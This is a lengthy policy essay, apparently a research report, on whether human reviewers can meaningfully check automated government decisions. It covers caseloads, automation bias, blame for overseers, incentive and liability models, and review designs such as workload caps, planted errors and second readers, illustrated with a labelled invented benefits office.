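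The Ombudsman didn't test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Overrides might have provided some of that information. If assessors could reject a result and give a reason, the department could look for types of client whose results they kept rejecting. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, but if only exceptional cases qualify, the department will learn less from it about ordinary ones.

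The department has meanwhile let assessors reopen and amend completed assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes this as a workaround. Editing helps if someone entered a wrong answer. But if the answers are right and the rules produce a poor result, the assessor can change the result only by entering a false answer. That would make the records less reliable and hide the assessor's disagreement from the department.

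Officials with the power to decide don't always use it. Since April 2022, Australian law has required employment officials to use discretion before they reduce or cancel a job seeker's income support. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports that the system nevertheless cancelled payments as soon as an official recorded that someone had broken the rules. The software still had no step at which officials could decide whether to cancel, and the Ombudsman found that they had not considered the question.

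### What separates these offices

Earlier research on oversight concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too much on machines. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) studied staff who used the Polish profiling system and found that their supervision of it also depended on policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology itself. The same official could therefore review recommendations actively in one office and only nominally in another.

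What people do before they see the machine's output seems to matter a great deal. The Douglas County teams had usually spent about ten minutes on a report before they opened the score, so they had already formed a view they could defend. The recruiters, by contrast, used the score to decide which applications to read. A red score led the manager to skip a candidate's answers, even though those answers might have changed the manager's mind.

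Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, has recently changed the order in which its caseworkers work. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that the service's system now attaches an AI summary of the evidence when a caseworker first opens a referral that arrived online. Caseworkers still have to review the evidence and make the decision. The service lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk, and its safeguards include training, quality checks and a rule that staff must read the source material. Illingworth worries most that a summary can leave out important evidence even when every sentence in it is accurate.

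The barring office has about 16 caseworkers for roughly 1,200 cases a month, or 75 each. Officers in the invented benefits office have 600 each a month, and 2,400 after the expansion. A barring caseworker who wants to read the whole file may well have time, although these files can be long. An officer with 2,400 cases a month has little chance of doing so, however much they want to. The number of cases also affects the order of work, because people with too many files need a way to choose which to read, and a score is the easiest one available.

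Who sees a disagreement also matters. The Douglas County workers disagreed with the score as a group, in front of colleagues who usually shared their view. Even so, one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score". An officer working alone has no such support. If managers review only overrides, the officer has to explain even a correct override but never a careless confirmation. The Kentucky judges faced a similar imbalance in public.

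Finally, rejecting a recommendation often takes more work than accepting it. A recruiter can dismiss a candidate marked red with one click but has to read the application to justify an interview. Suppose an override in the invented office takes 15 minutes after the expansion, because the officer has to call the claimant, write reasons and change the payment. At an average of 3.75 minutes per case, one override takes as long as four claims. An officer judged on the number of cases cleared would have a strong reason to avoid overrides.

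The extra time that overrides take is a smaller burden on the office as a whole than it seems to the officer. If the officers somehow knew which 2,400 recommendations were wrong, overriding all of them would take 600 of the 3,000 hours, leaving a little over three minutes for each of the other 45,600 claims. Extra effort doesn't always stop people from overriding, either. In Allegheny County, staff departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, but they could see the correct information for themselves, which probably made the extra step easier to justify.

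## Does required human review protect the person affected or the organisation?

An officer's approval can help an agency even when it does nothing for the claimant. If the claimant with the late wages complains about being refused, the agency can answer that a trained officer, free to override the software, looked at her claim and agreed with it. That answer sounds just as convincing when the review was only nominal.

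Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, from a White House policy framework to state legislation.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human review can do harm because people can't reliably do what the rules require. Policymakers assume they can, so agencies keep using systems they should have fixed or rejected.

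Green argues that an agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with a token reviewer. Rules that stress discretion rely on people to override the machine in the right cases, but most of the research he cites finds that people are bad at judging when to do so. Rules on "meaningful" review require more, but he objects that officials in most high-stakes settings already have the power to override, that explanations can backfire, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

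He also argues that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making them. This is persuasive for risk scores but less so for the late wages, because an officer who calls the claimant doesn't need to predict better than the software if she learns a fact it lacks.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is an example of this false assurance. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since a score that is not allowed to change any sentence has no use. The court's position is less contradictory than that, because a score could properly influence a sentence without settling it.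 But if the court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, as Green says, telling judges to use discretion did not improve the tool.

Oversight also lets leaders take credit for a system and pass on the blame. Austria's public employment service praised an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, then defended it as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had since faced discipline. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more careful, but he assigns more responsibility to the police leaders who chose the system and the vendors who supplied it.

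Green's claim about what people can do looks too strong given the later child welfare trials, in which children did better when workers had a score and were free to depart from it. His claim about false assurance still holds, because it requires only that agencies rely on reviewers without checking whether they catch errors. He adds that perfect reviewers could not fix a system that is unjust even when it is accurate, and that they would make it harder to oppose.

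### Justifying the system before using it

Green would require an agency to justify using a system before adopting it, in a report on whether the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is, judged by rigorous tests and openness about its code and data. The software can mostly decide if the decision needs little discretion and the system is trustworthy, but people should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the system is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency adds software only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

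If the plan includes reviewers, the agency would also have to show that they can do the job. Green suggests experiments with lay people first and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. He models this partly on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

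In the invented benefits office, the same software might need two justifications, because applying an income limit takes little discretion and recovering an overpayment takes a lot. The experiments would also have to copy the office's working conditions. If officers caught 70% of the errors in a trial with 15 minutes per case, that would be weak evidence of how many they catch in 3.75 minutes. Tying the approval to a maximum caseload would make sense, because the agency would then have to test again before quadrupling the caseload. Testing and approval would be slow, though, and claimants would meanwhile be subject to the mistakes of the existing process.

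### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator in an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had only limited control. The term refers to the front part of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person takes the damage to protect the system.

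One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the remaining pumps, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

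The managers' role is the part that also applies to an office. In the invented office, a manager extends the software to more benefits and keeps the same 20 officers. On the illustrative detection curve used earlier, each officer goes from missing about nine wrong recommendations a month to missing about 86. The officers are as able and honest as before. The manager's decision accounts for each officer's 77 additional errors, but all 86 are recorded under that officer's name.

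Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry had implicated the manufacturer. Errors in benefits decisions also tend to emerge slowly, through appeals, which should give investigators time to look at the workload. But a benefits officer is in a weaker position than the technicians, because the officer could often have found the evidence in the file or with one telephone call.

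*Don't blame me* (2026) ties an overseer's moral responsibility to both understanding the situation and causally contributing to the outcome, and casts doubt on whether overseers working under constraints can meet these conditions. By that standard, an officer who had 15 minutes and didn't open the file deserves much more blame than one who had under four minutes and checked what they could.

### What the officer risks

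Elish writes about public blame, which can differ from legal liability. A claimant who challenges a refusal usually sues the agency, and the AI Act's oversight duties fall on organisations. A salaried officer is more likely to face discipline, from a bad appraisal to dismissal. Where a mistake can kill someone, criminal charges are also possible. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter, although Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian and the car's own automatic braking was switched off.

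An officer can get into trouble for agreeing with the software or for overriding it, but the two risks are rarely equal. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who feels an extra loss when they depart from a recommendation that turns out to be right. Suppose every mistake costs the officer 1, and a mistaken override costs an extra amount d. The officer then does best to override only if

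probability that the recommendation is wrong > (1 + d) ÷ (2 + d)

With no extra loss, the officer overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If d is 3, the officer overrides only when more than 80% sure that the recommendation is wrong. Becoming that sure takes time, so an officer in a hurry will confirm many recommendations that they think are probably wrong.

Kentucky's bail judges behaved as if a recommendation protected them from some blame. In June 2011 the state began to recommend that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that this increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The share of lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only minor charges and had no recorded risk factors.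 Judges learned almost nothing new about these people from the recommendation, which supports the explanation that it changed their decisions by reducing the blame they might face.

#### Protection for people who override

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) gives legal protection to one group of reviewers, the people who oversee automated systems in platform work, such as driving or delivering for an app. They must have the competence, training and authority to do so, "including for overriding automated decisions", as the National Law Review quotes the directive. Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) adds that these staff have special protection from adverse treatment. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024).

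This protects someone who reinstates a courier's account against the software's advice. It doesn't cover a benefits or visa officer, who has to rely on general employment law and whatever the agency promises. Reprisals may also be hard to prove. An employer could say it disciplined a reviewer for missing a target, when the reviewer missed it because overrides take longer than confirmations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) addresses this by defining reviewers as having authority only if overriding doesn't harm their career "under a throughput metric". To meet that definition, an office that counts cleared cases would have to give extra credit for overrides or stop using the count in appraisals.

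### Would penalties make review better?

Penalising reviewers might help if they miss errors because they face no consequences for it. Bauer's formal model, published in September 2026, deals with penalties and human oversight, but the penalties fall on firms, under their contracts with clients.

Bauer notes that a client can't see whether a firm keeps capable people behind its AI. The firm can show that it does by promising to pay if the work fails. Suppose the work is worth €100,000 and the client could prove a failure only half the time. The firm must then promise at least €200,000 to cover the client's loss on average. It must also be able to pay that much, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise.

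English courts may enforce a payment above the actual loss if it is in proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that they would count the upkeep of human oversight as such an interest, but only in cases where the penalties people expect courts to enforce are large enough to tell real oversight from pretence. This makes the law depend on expectations about the law:

next expected multiple of the loss = 1 + 3 × (share of cases in which the present expected multiple is large enough)

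The 3 comes from his estimate that English courts might enforce up to four times the loss. If people expect courts to enforce only the loss itself, no case qualifies and the multiple stays at 1, but if they expect four times the loss, every case qualifies and it stays at 4. The tipping point between them is 1.77. Expectations below it fall to 1, where no promise can show that oversight is real, and those above it rise to 4. If insurers stop covering AI liability and firms can no longer credibly promise 1.77 times the loss, the multiple can fall to 1 and, in the basic version of the model, stay there after insurers resume cover.

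The mathematics follows from the assumptions, but Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and he set the numbers by calibration. The model also fits salaried officials badly. A benefits claimant can't choose another agency or negotiate a penalty clause, and an officer can't hire colleagues to improve the review. The model fits better where an agency pays a contractor to do the reviews. A penalty would then fall on the company that sets the reviewers' hours, although the company might respond by disciplining its staff instead of giving them more time.

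Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, do model individual reviewers, but with rewards instead of penalties. Each reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and more effort catches more of the AI's errors. Bonuses for finding errors have to grow as the errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues prove that any pay based only on whether the final answers are correct must also grow, without limit. A fine for each missed error would have to grow too, and no civil service could keep raising it.

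Their remedy is to plant errors and pay a bonus for each one caught. In their simplest example, if 5% of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is worth 20 times the effort of checking one case fully, a reviewer catches half of all errors, however accurate the AI is. This works because the reviewer can choose to try harder, but an officer with 3.75 minutes per case can check one claim more carefully only by taking time from another.

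Liability research supports a similar conclusion. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh) finds that making the operators of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it gets them to monitor the system. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) finds that the user should bear all the liability if they judge the AI's accuracy correctly, but that shifting some of it to the manufacturer can help if they overestimate it. The user in the second paper decides whether to buy the AI and can afford to pay for the harm. In a benefits office, that user is the agency, not the officer, who didn't choose the software and may not be free to stop using it.

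### The case for a responsible person

Even people who distrust human review often want someone to answer for a decision. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, complains that reviewers get responsibility without power, but thinks the wish for a human decision-maker reflects a real need to question decisions and hear them justified in terms people can discuss.

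A named officer makes that possible, and the office has time for the conversations. If 5% of the 48,000 claimants each wanted ten minutes, the calls would take 400 of the office's 3,000 hours and cut the average review from 3.75 minutes to 3.25. But the officer may have little to tell them. Someone who handles 2,400 claims a month won't remember the one with the late wages, and if the note on file reads "figure matches", the claimant learns nothing that wasn't in the letter. She can get a real answer only if the officer has time to read the file again or had time to write down proper reasons at the start.

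Software can't offer mercy on its own account. The officer spread the claimant's debt over ten months because she had asked about the rent. A five-minute call about hardship takes longer than the average review after the expansion, so hurried officers will mostly show mercy to people whose trouble is already in the file, which favours claimants who know what to write. Giving officers more time may not be enough. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk assessment.

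A person may also notice something no rule foresaw, as the Douglas County team did when a worker asked what had caused a child's cuts. The evidence from bail judges is discouraging, however. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* finds that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Other aims can't easily explain this, because the law told the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. But judges usually decide bail within minutes, so the result may reflect hurried judgement as much as judgement in general. One judge in ten did not do worse than the algorithm, and an agency would want to know what those judges did differently.

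The most general defence of human review is that its failures come from agencies understaffing it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) partly supports this. It traces over-reliance on AI mainly to incentives that give people no reason to check, and finds that better-designed bonuses improve how well people and AI perform together. The same bonuses increased mental effort and reduced the number of tasks people completed, so careful review took time even when people wanted to do it.

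Clyde objects that an organisation with enough staff to review each decision until they could justify it as their own wouldn't need the automation. That goes too far if software makes the work quicker. If software cuts the work on a claim from 45 minutes to 15, as in the earlier example, the expanded office could employ the 80 officers it needs for proper reviews and still save two-thirds of the labour. It has only 20 because the agency chose to save more, and the officers had no part in that choice. If a manager had to sign for the caseload and the hours each month, as the officers sign for each refusal, the claimant would know whom to ask about the four-minute reviews.

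## Which ways of organising the work let one person do both jobs?

Whoever sets the caseload can also change how officers spend their hours. The most detailed current advice is the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) issued in May 2026 to help EU institutions assess their own practice. Its measures include a maximum workload for each shift, a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions, planted errors, periodic tests of staff without the software, and an easy-to-use appeals process.

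If a system often needs human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS advises keeping it out of use until someone fixes it, rather than relying on these measures to make up for bad software. The EDPS gives no figure for the maximum workload and doesn't rank the measures. An office that can't afford all of them has to work out what each would cost and which job it would help with.

| Arrangement | Job it mainly serves | Main cost |
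| --- | --- | --- |
| Workload cap | Both | More staff, or cases that wait or go unreviewed |
| Full review of the riskiest cases only | Checking | No human consideration for everyone else |
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | Deciding | The time of a full decision |
| Two independent reviewers | Both | Up to twice the hours |
| Planted errors | Checking | Time spent on false cases |
| Reasons for agreement | Deciding | Perhaps a minute per case |
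| AI help with checking | Checking | Testing, and some misplaced trust |
| Automating only favourable outcomes | Deciding, for proposed refusals | Overpayments that nobody notices |
| Open automation with appeal | Deciding, for people who appeal | Uncorrected errors for people who don't |

### Capping the workload

A cap limits how many cases an officer can receive in a shift, while a production target sets a minimum. If an officer in the invented benefits office reviews claims for 7.5 hours a day and each claim needs 15 minutes, the cap is 30 claims a day, or 600 a month.

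Between 2016 and 2019, under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the welfare agency compared people's tax records with the income they had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to performance targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

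A cap on claims per officer helps with both jobs, because officers can use the extra time to consider the claim or to test the recommendation. The evidence for a cap is mostly indirect, from cases like the promoted patent examiners, whose work got worse when they had fewer hours. The main problem is that a cap doesn't add staff hours. Twenty officers could review only 12,000 of the 48,000 monthly claims, so the agency would need either 60 more officers or a rule for the other 36,000.

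*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, combines limits on each reviewer's load with sorting actions by risk. Software can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, and people review those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have a large effect. A refused benefit is hard to classify because the agency can reverse the refusal three months later but can't give the claimant back a flat she lost in the meantime.

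Counting claims is also a crude way to set the limit. An officer whose 30 claims all involve irregular pay may be badly overloaded without exceeding the limit. It would be better to estimate the minutes each type of claim needs and limit the total.

### Reviewing every case or only some

With 20 officers and 48,000 claims, the office can spend 3.75 minutes on every claim or 15 minutes on a quarter of them. On the illustrative detection curve, the quick review of every claim catches about 675 of the 2,400 errors. A 15-minute review catches about 70% of the errors in the claims reviewed, so the number caught by reviewing only the riskiest quarter depends on how many errors that quarter contains.

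| Share of all errors in the reviewed quarter | Errors caught | Errors among the 36,000 unreviewed claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% (no better than a random choice) | 420 | 1,800 |
| 40% | 670 | 1,440 |
| 70% | 1,175 | 720 |
| 90% | 1,510 | 240 |

The break-even share is about 40%, but it depends on how the number of errors caught rises with review time. If the first five minutes of a review find nothing, a quick look at every file catches no errors, and reviewing any selection of files for longer does better. If officers catch half the errors however long they take, they should look at every file.

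As a compromise, officers could spend nine minutes on each claim in the riskiest quarter and two minutes on each of the rest. If the riskiest quarter held 70% of the errors, officers would catch about 1,015 errors. But opening a file and writing a note was assumed to take two minutes, so officers would have no time to assess the claims of the other 36,000 people.

If officers reviewed only the riskiest quarter, no human would consider those 36,000 people. Under the UK's draft guidance, the decisions about them would be solely automated, like the rejections of the low-scoring job applicants described earlier. Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

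Using software to select cases for an officer to review is less of a legal problem than letting it decide cases without review. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that agencies can select cases by risk without special legislation if they first investigate and address the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically. Ministers explained in a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, that this applies when any consequences for the person follow only after meaningful human involvement. An agency could send 12,000 claims to its officers on this basis, but it would need another legal basis to let the software refuse any of the rest.

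#### Finding the riskiest cases

The calculation also assumes that the office can tell which claims are risky. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used government audit data to simulate several ways of choosing what to check in SNAP, the American food benefit. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefit costs, so states have a strong reason to catch errors before they pay claims.

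In one version of the simulation, reviewers started with the cases that a statistical model rated riskiest and searched whole categories, such as income, spending 10 minutes on each. In another, a language model flagged specific discrepancies in the files, and reviewers spent five minutes on each flag. In a combined version, reviewers used the risk scores to decide which flags to check first, then moved on to cases without flags.

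Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, combining risk scores with AI flags brought 26 below that level, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combination and risk scores alone reached the target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time. Part of this advantage comes from the assumptions that checking a flag takes half as long as searching a category and corrects a real error 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a search. The combination still needed less time in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but it is not yet known whether AI can find these errors reliably in practice.

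The AI in the simulation also can't find income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The results don't show whether fewer people would be wrongly refused. In the late-wages example, the payroll record shows no pay for two months and then three months' pay at once, which an AI could well flag. It couldn't flag the rent arrears, because they weren't in the file.

Probability of error is not the only thing that matters when choosing cases. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes also considering the impact of an error, the cost of the review and whether a reviewer can do anything about the problem. A simple version for a benefits office would be:

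priority = probability of error × harm × chance that review corrects it ÷ minutes needed

Suppose one claim has a 20% chance of a €20 error and takes five minutes to review. Another has an 8% chance of a wrongful €600 refusal and takes 15 minutes. If officers are equally likely to correct either error, the second claim deserves priority even though it is less likely to be wrong, because each minute spent reviewing it corrects four times as much error in euros, on average. However, euros are a poor measure of harm, since €20 matters more to some people than to others.

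Whatever ranking it uses, the office needs to check some of the claims ranked as safe. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends full reviews of a random sample, because otherwise nobody examines the places where the AI makes the same mistake repeatedly. With 5% of its hours, the office could fully review 600 of the 36,000 low-priority claims each month. Officers would find about eight errors if 2% of those claims were wrong, as in the 70% example, and about 21 if the ranking was useless and 5% were wrong. After a few months, the office would have a fairly good idea which rate was closer to the truth.

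The EDPS gives auditing 10% of decision logs as an example. At 48,000 decisions a month, that means 4,800 logs, which would take 1,200 hours at 15 minutes each. The office would have time only for a much less thorough audit or a smaller sample. In its earlier paper, the EDPS warned that sampling usually finds mistakes after they have caused harm.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence that a machine's risk score can direct human attention well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, one radiologist read each low- or intermediate-risk mammogram and two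 read each high-risk one, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also helped the radiologists interpret the mammograms.

In the trial, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers were diagnosed between screenings in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse. Radiologists' screen-reading work also fell by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research.

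The trial can't separate the effect of sorting the images from the effect of helping radiologists read them. Every woman in the AI group had at least one radiologist look at her images, so the trial supports giving some cases a second review more than it supports giving 36,000 people no human review.

The results apply best to accuracy checks. A woman either has cancer or doesn't, and biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes, so researchers can tell whether the sorting worked. If an officer deducts €40 a month from a claimant's benefit when €20 would have been fairer, no later test will reveal the mistake. Software trained on past corrections would learn which errors officers had noticed, and it could rate harsh but lawful decisions as safe every time.

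Radiologists also have much of what they need in the images, but an officer may need to question the claimant, and the answers can change which facts matter. The officer can't tell from a low risk score that there are no questions to ask.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An office can protect independent judgement by hiding the recommendation until the officer has recorded a provisional decision and the main reason for it. The officer then sees the recommendation and looks at the file again if it differs from their decision. The EDPS suggests this for work that isn't urgent and notes that some radiologists already do it.

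Some evidence supports hiding the recommendation at first. In *AI Knows Best?*, people who didn't see the AI's suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the questions it got wrong than people who did. This doesn't show what happens when people see the suggestion later, and the pathologists described earlier tended to stick to their first view even when the AI was right. The child welfare teams in Douglas County also questioned the score more readily than their own decision.

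The arrangement works well for the deciding job, and if disagreement actually leads to a second look, it also helps with checking. But an officer needs enough time to form a proper first view. At 3.75 minutes per claim, the provisional decision might be little more than a guess, which the officer might then defend.

An office could save time by hiding only the part of a recommendation that calls for judgement. For an overpaid benefit, the software could show its calculation of the debt at once, beside the payslips, but hide its proposed repayment plan until the officer has asked about hardship and chosen a plan. The officer would then check the arithmetic and make the discretionary decision, which is close to doing both jobs on the same claim.

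*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they stay engaged and keep their skills. Deciding 1% of the 48,000 claims without any recommendation, at 15 minutes each, would take officers 120 hours a month. The office could compare these decisions with the software's answers, which would also provide the periodic testing without software that the EDPS recommends.

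### A second reviewer

Two people can review a case in parallel, without knowing each other's answers, or in sequence, with one checking the other's decision. According to the EDPS, parallel review reduces the influence of the first opinion on the second, while sequential review gives the second person a decision to reflect on and challenge.

If two officers each independently catch 70% of errors, both will miss only 9%, so together they catch 91%, but this takes twice the time. If the office instead splits 15 minutes between them, each catches about 47% on the illustrative curve, and together they catch 72%, barely more than the 70% that one officer catches in 15 minutes.

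Even that small gain assumes that officers don't tend to miss the same errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on software security, cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem. If two benefits officers had learned the same mistaken rule about late wages, both would confirm the refusal.

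The EDPS checklist calls for more than one independent reviewer for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Almost every benefits decision has legal effects. Two 15-minute reviews of all 48,000 claims would take 24,000 hours a month, the work of 160 officers, so an agency would probably have to reserve second reviews for refusals and large debts. The checklist also calls for a way to resolve disagreements, which is essential for judgements about proportionality because careful officers can disagree about them.

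#### Using the software as the second reader

The second reader can be AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another mammography trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI didn't reduce cancer detection. The trial also tested AI as a third reader. The radiologists didn't see its results, and a high AI score sent the images to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them.

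A benefits office could similarly have an officer decide each claim first and then compare the answer with the software's. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, the officer is right 80% of the time and the software 95%, and the officer's mistakes are independent of the software's. They will disagree on 23% of claims and agree on the wrong answer in 1%. If a colleague then decides the disputed claims, the colleague has to get at least about 83% of them right for the process to make fewer errors than the software alone. A colleague no better than the first officer would make the results slightly worse than the software's.

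The colleague should therefore have more time, more experience or information the officer lacked, such as the claimant's account. This adds fairly little work, since only about a quarter of claims need a second person, but the first officer still needs time to decide all of them.

### Planting errors

Airports test their security screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times, then immediately tells the screener whether they spotted the item. The EDPS recommends similarly planting errors to test people who supervise automated decisions, provided that the tests don't harm anyone or make the staff's work worse.

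A benefits office could add invented claims to its queue, each with a known mistake in the recommendation, so that they make up about 1% of the total. That would be 480 claims a month, which would take only 30 hours to review at 3.75 minutes each. The office would learn fairly precisely how often its officers catch those errors, but each officer would see only 24 of them. An officer who catches half of all errors could easily score from 30% to 70% in one month, so managers shouldn't use a single month's result in an appraisal.

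A reviewer can notice an error without correcting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound assessments. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right. An office should therefore measure whether the officer changes the outcome.

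Planted errors also have to resemble the software's real mistakes. Ghanem's article gives a formula for how many errors get past both the system that makes them and the person or system that checks it:

share of cases with an undetected error = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when errors are most common in the cases where reviewers are most likely to miss them. Suppose half of all claims involve ordinary pay and half involve irregular pay. The software gets 1% of the ordinary-pay claims wrong, and officers miss 10% of those errors. It gets 9% of the irregular-pay claims wrong, and officers miss half of those errors. Overall, 2.3% of claims have an undetected error, more than the 1.5% obtained by multiplying the average error rate of 5% by the average miss rate of 30%. Officers catch 54% of the real errors, but the office would measure a detection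 rate of 70% if it planted errors evenly across both kinds of claim.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having people judge past cases with plenty of time, then inserting those cases into the normal queue to see what reviewers catch under pressure. An agency could also vary the time allowed and replace the invented detection curve with one based on its own staff's results.

Planting errors helps only with the checking job. A test can show whether an officer noticed that the wrong month's wages were used, but it can't establish how much a particular claimant should repay.

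### Reasons for agreeing

When officers have to explain only their overrides, the extra work discourages them from overriding. Requiring them to explain agreement too reduces the difference in work, and gives the organisation some evidence that they considered the claim. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019).

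The EDPS reports that an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Having officers record their reasons would help show how many of them had thought about the case.

If officers spent an extra minute per claim writing a reason, it would take 800 of the office's 3,000 hours. On the illustrative curve, cutting the review from 3.75 minutes to 2.75 would reduce the errors caught from about 675 to 520, unless writing the reason made officers more careful. If they had 15 minutes per claim, losing one minute would lower the detection rate by only two percentage points, so it makes sense to reduce the workload before asking for written reasons.

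Officers should also be asked questions they can't answer without checking, such as "Which months does this pay cover?", because they can write "figure matches" without thinking. PPC Land (2025) reports that some respondents to a Dutch consultation on human intervention suggested control questions and mixed results to discourage routine approval. Others worried that organisations would shift responsibility onto individual reviewers for errors caused by wider decisions. Signed reasons could make this easier, so the file should also record how much time the officer had.

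### AI help with checking

An AI assistant is most useful when a reviewer can check its answer faster than they could find it alone. In the Los Angeles default judgment experiment, the assistant located quotations in the case files and confirmed that they appeared there before drafting its recommendation. Worledge and colleagues found that students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt, which required searching through many pages. The improvement in checking who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning, wasn't statistically significant.

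If benefits officers saved about 26% of their time, as the students did, they could do about five minutes' worth of checking in 3.75 minutes and catch about 860 errors instead of 675. That would be useful, but the software would have to save 75% of their time for them to do in 3.75 minutes what they could do in 15.

Other forms of help have done less for accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their final accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where the AI had low confidence. One form of help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but didn't significantly raise it when the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed.

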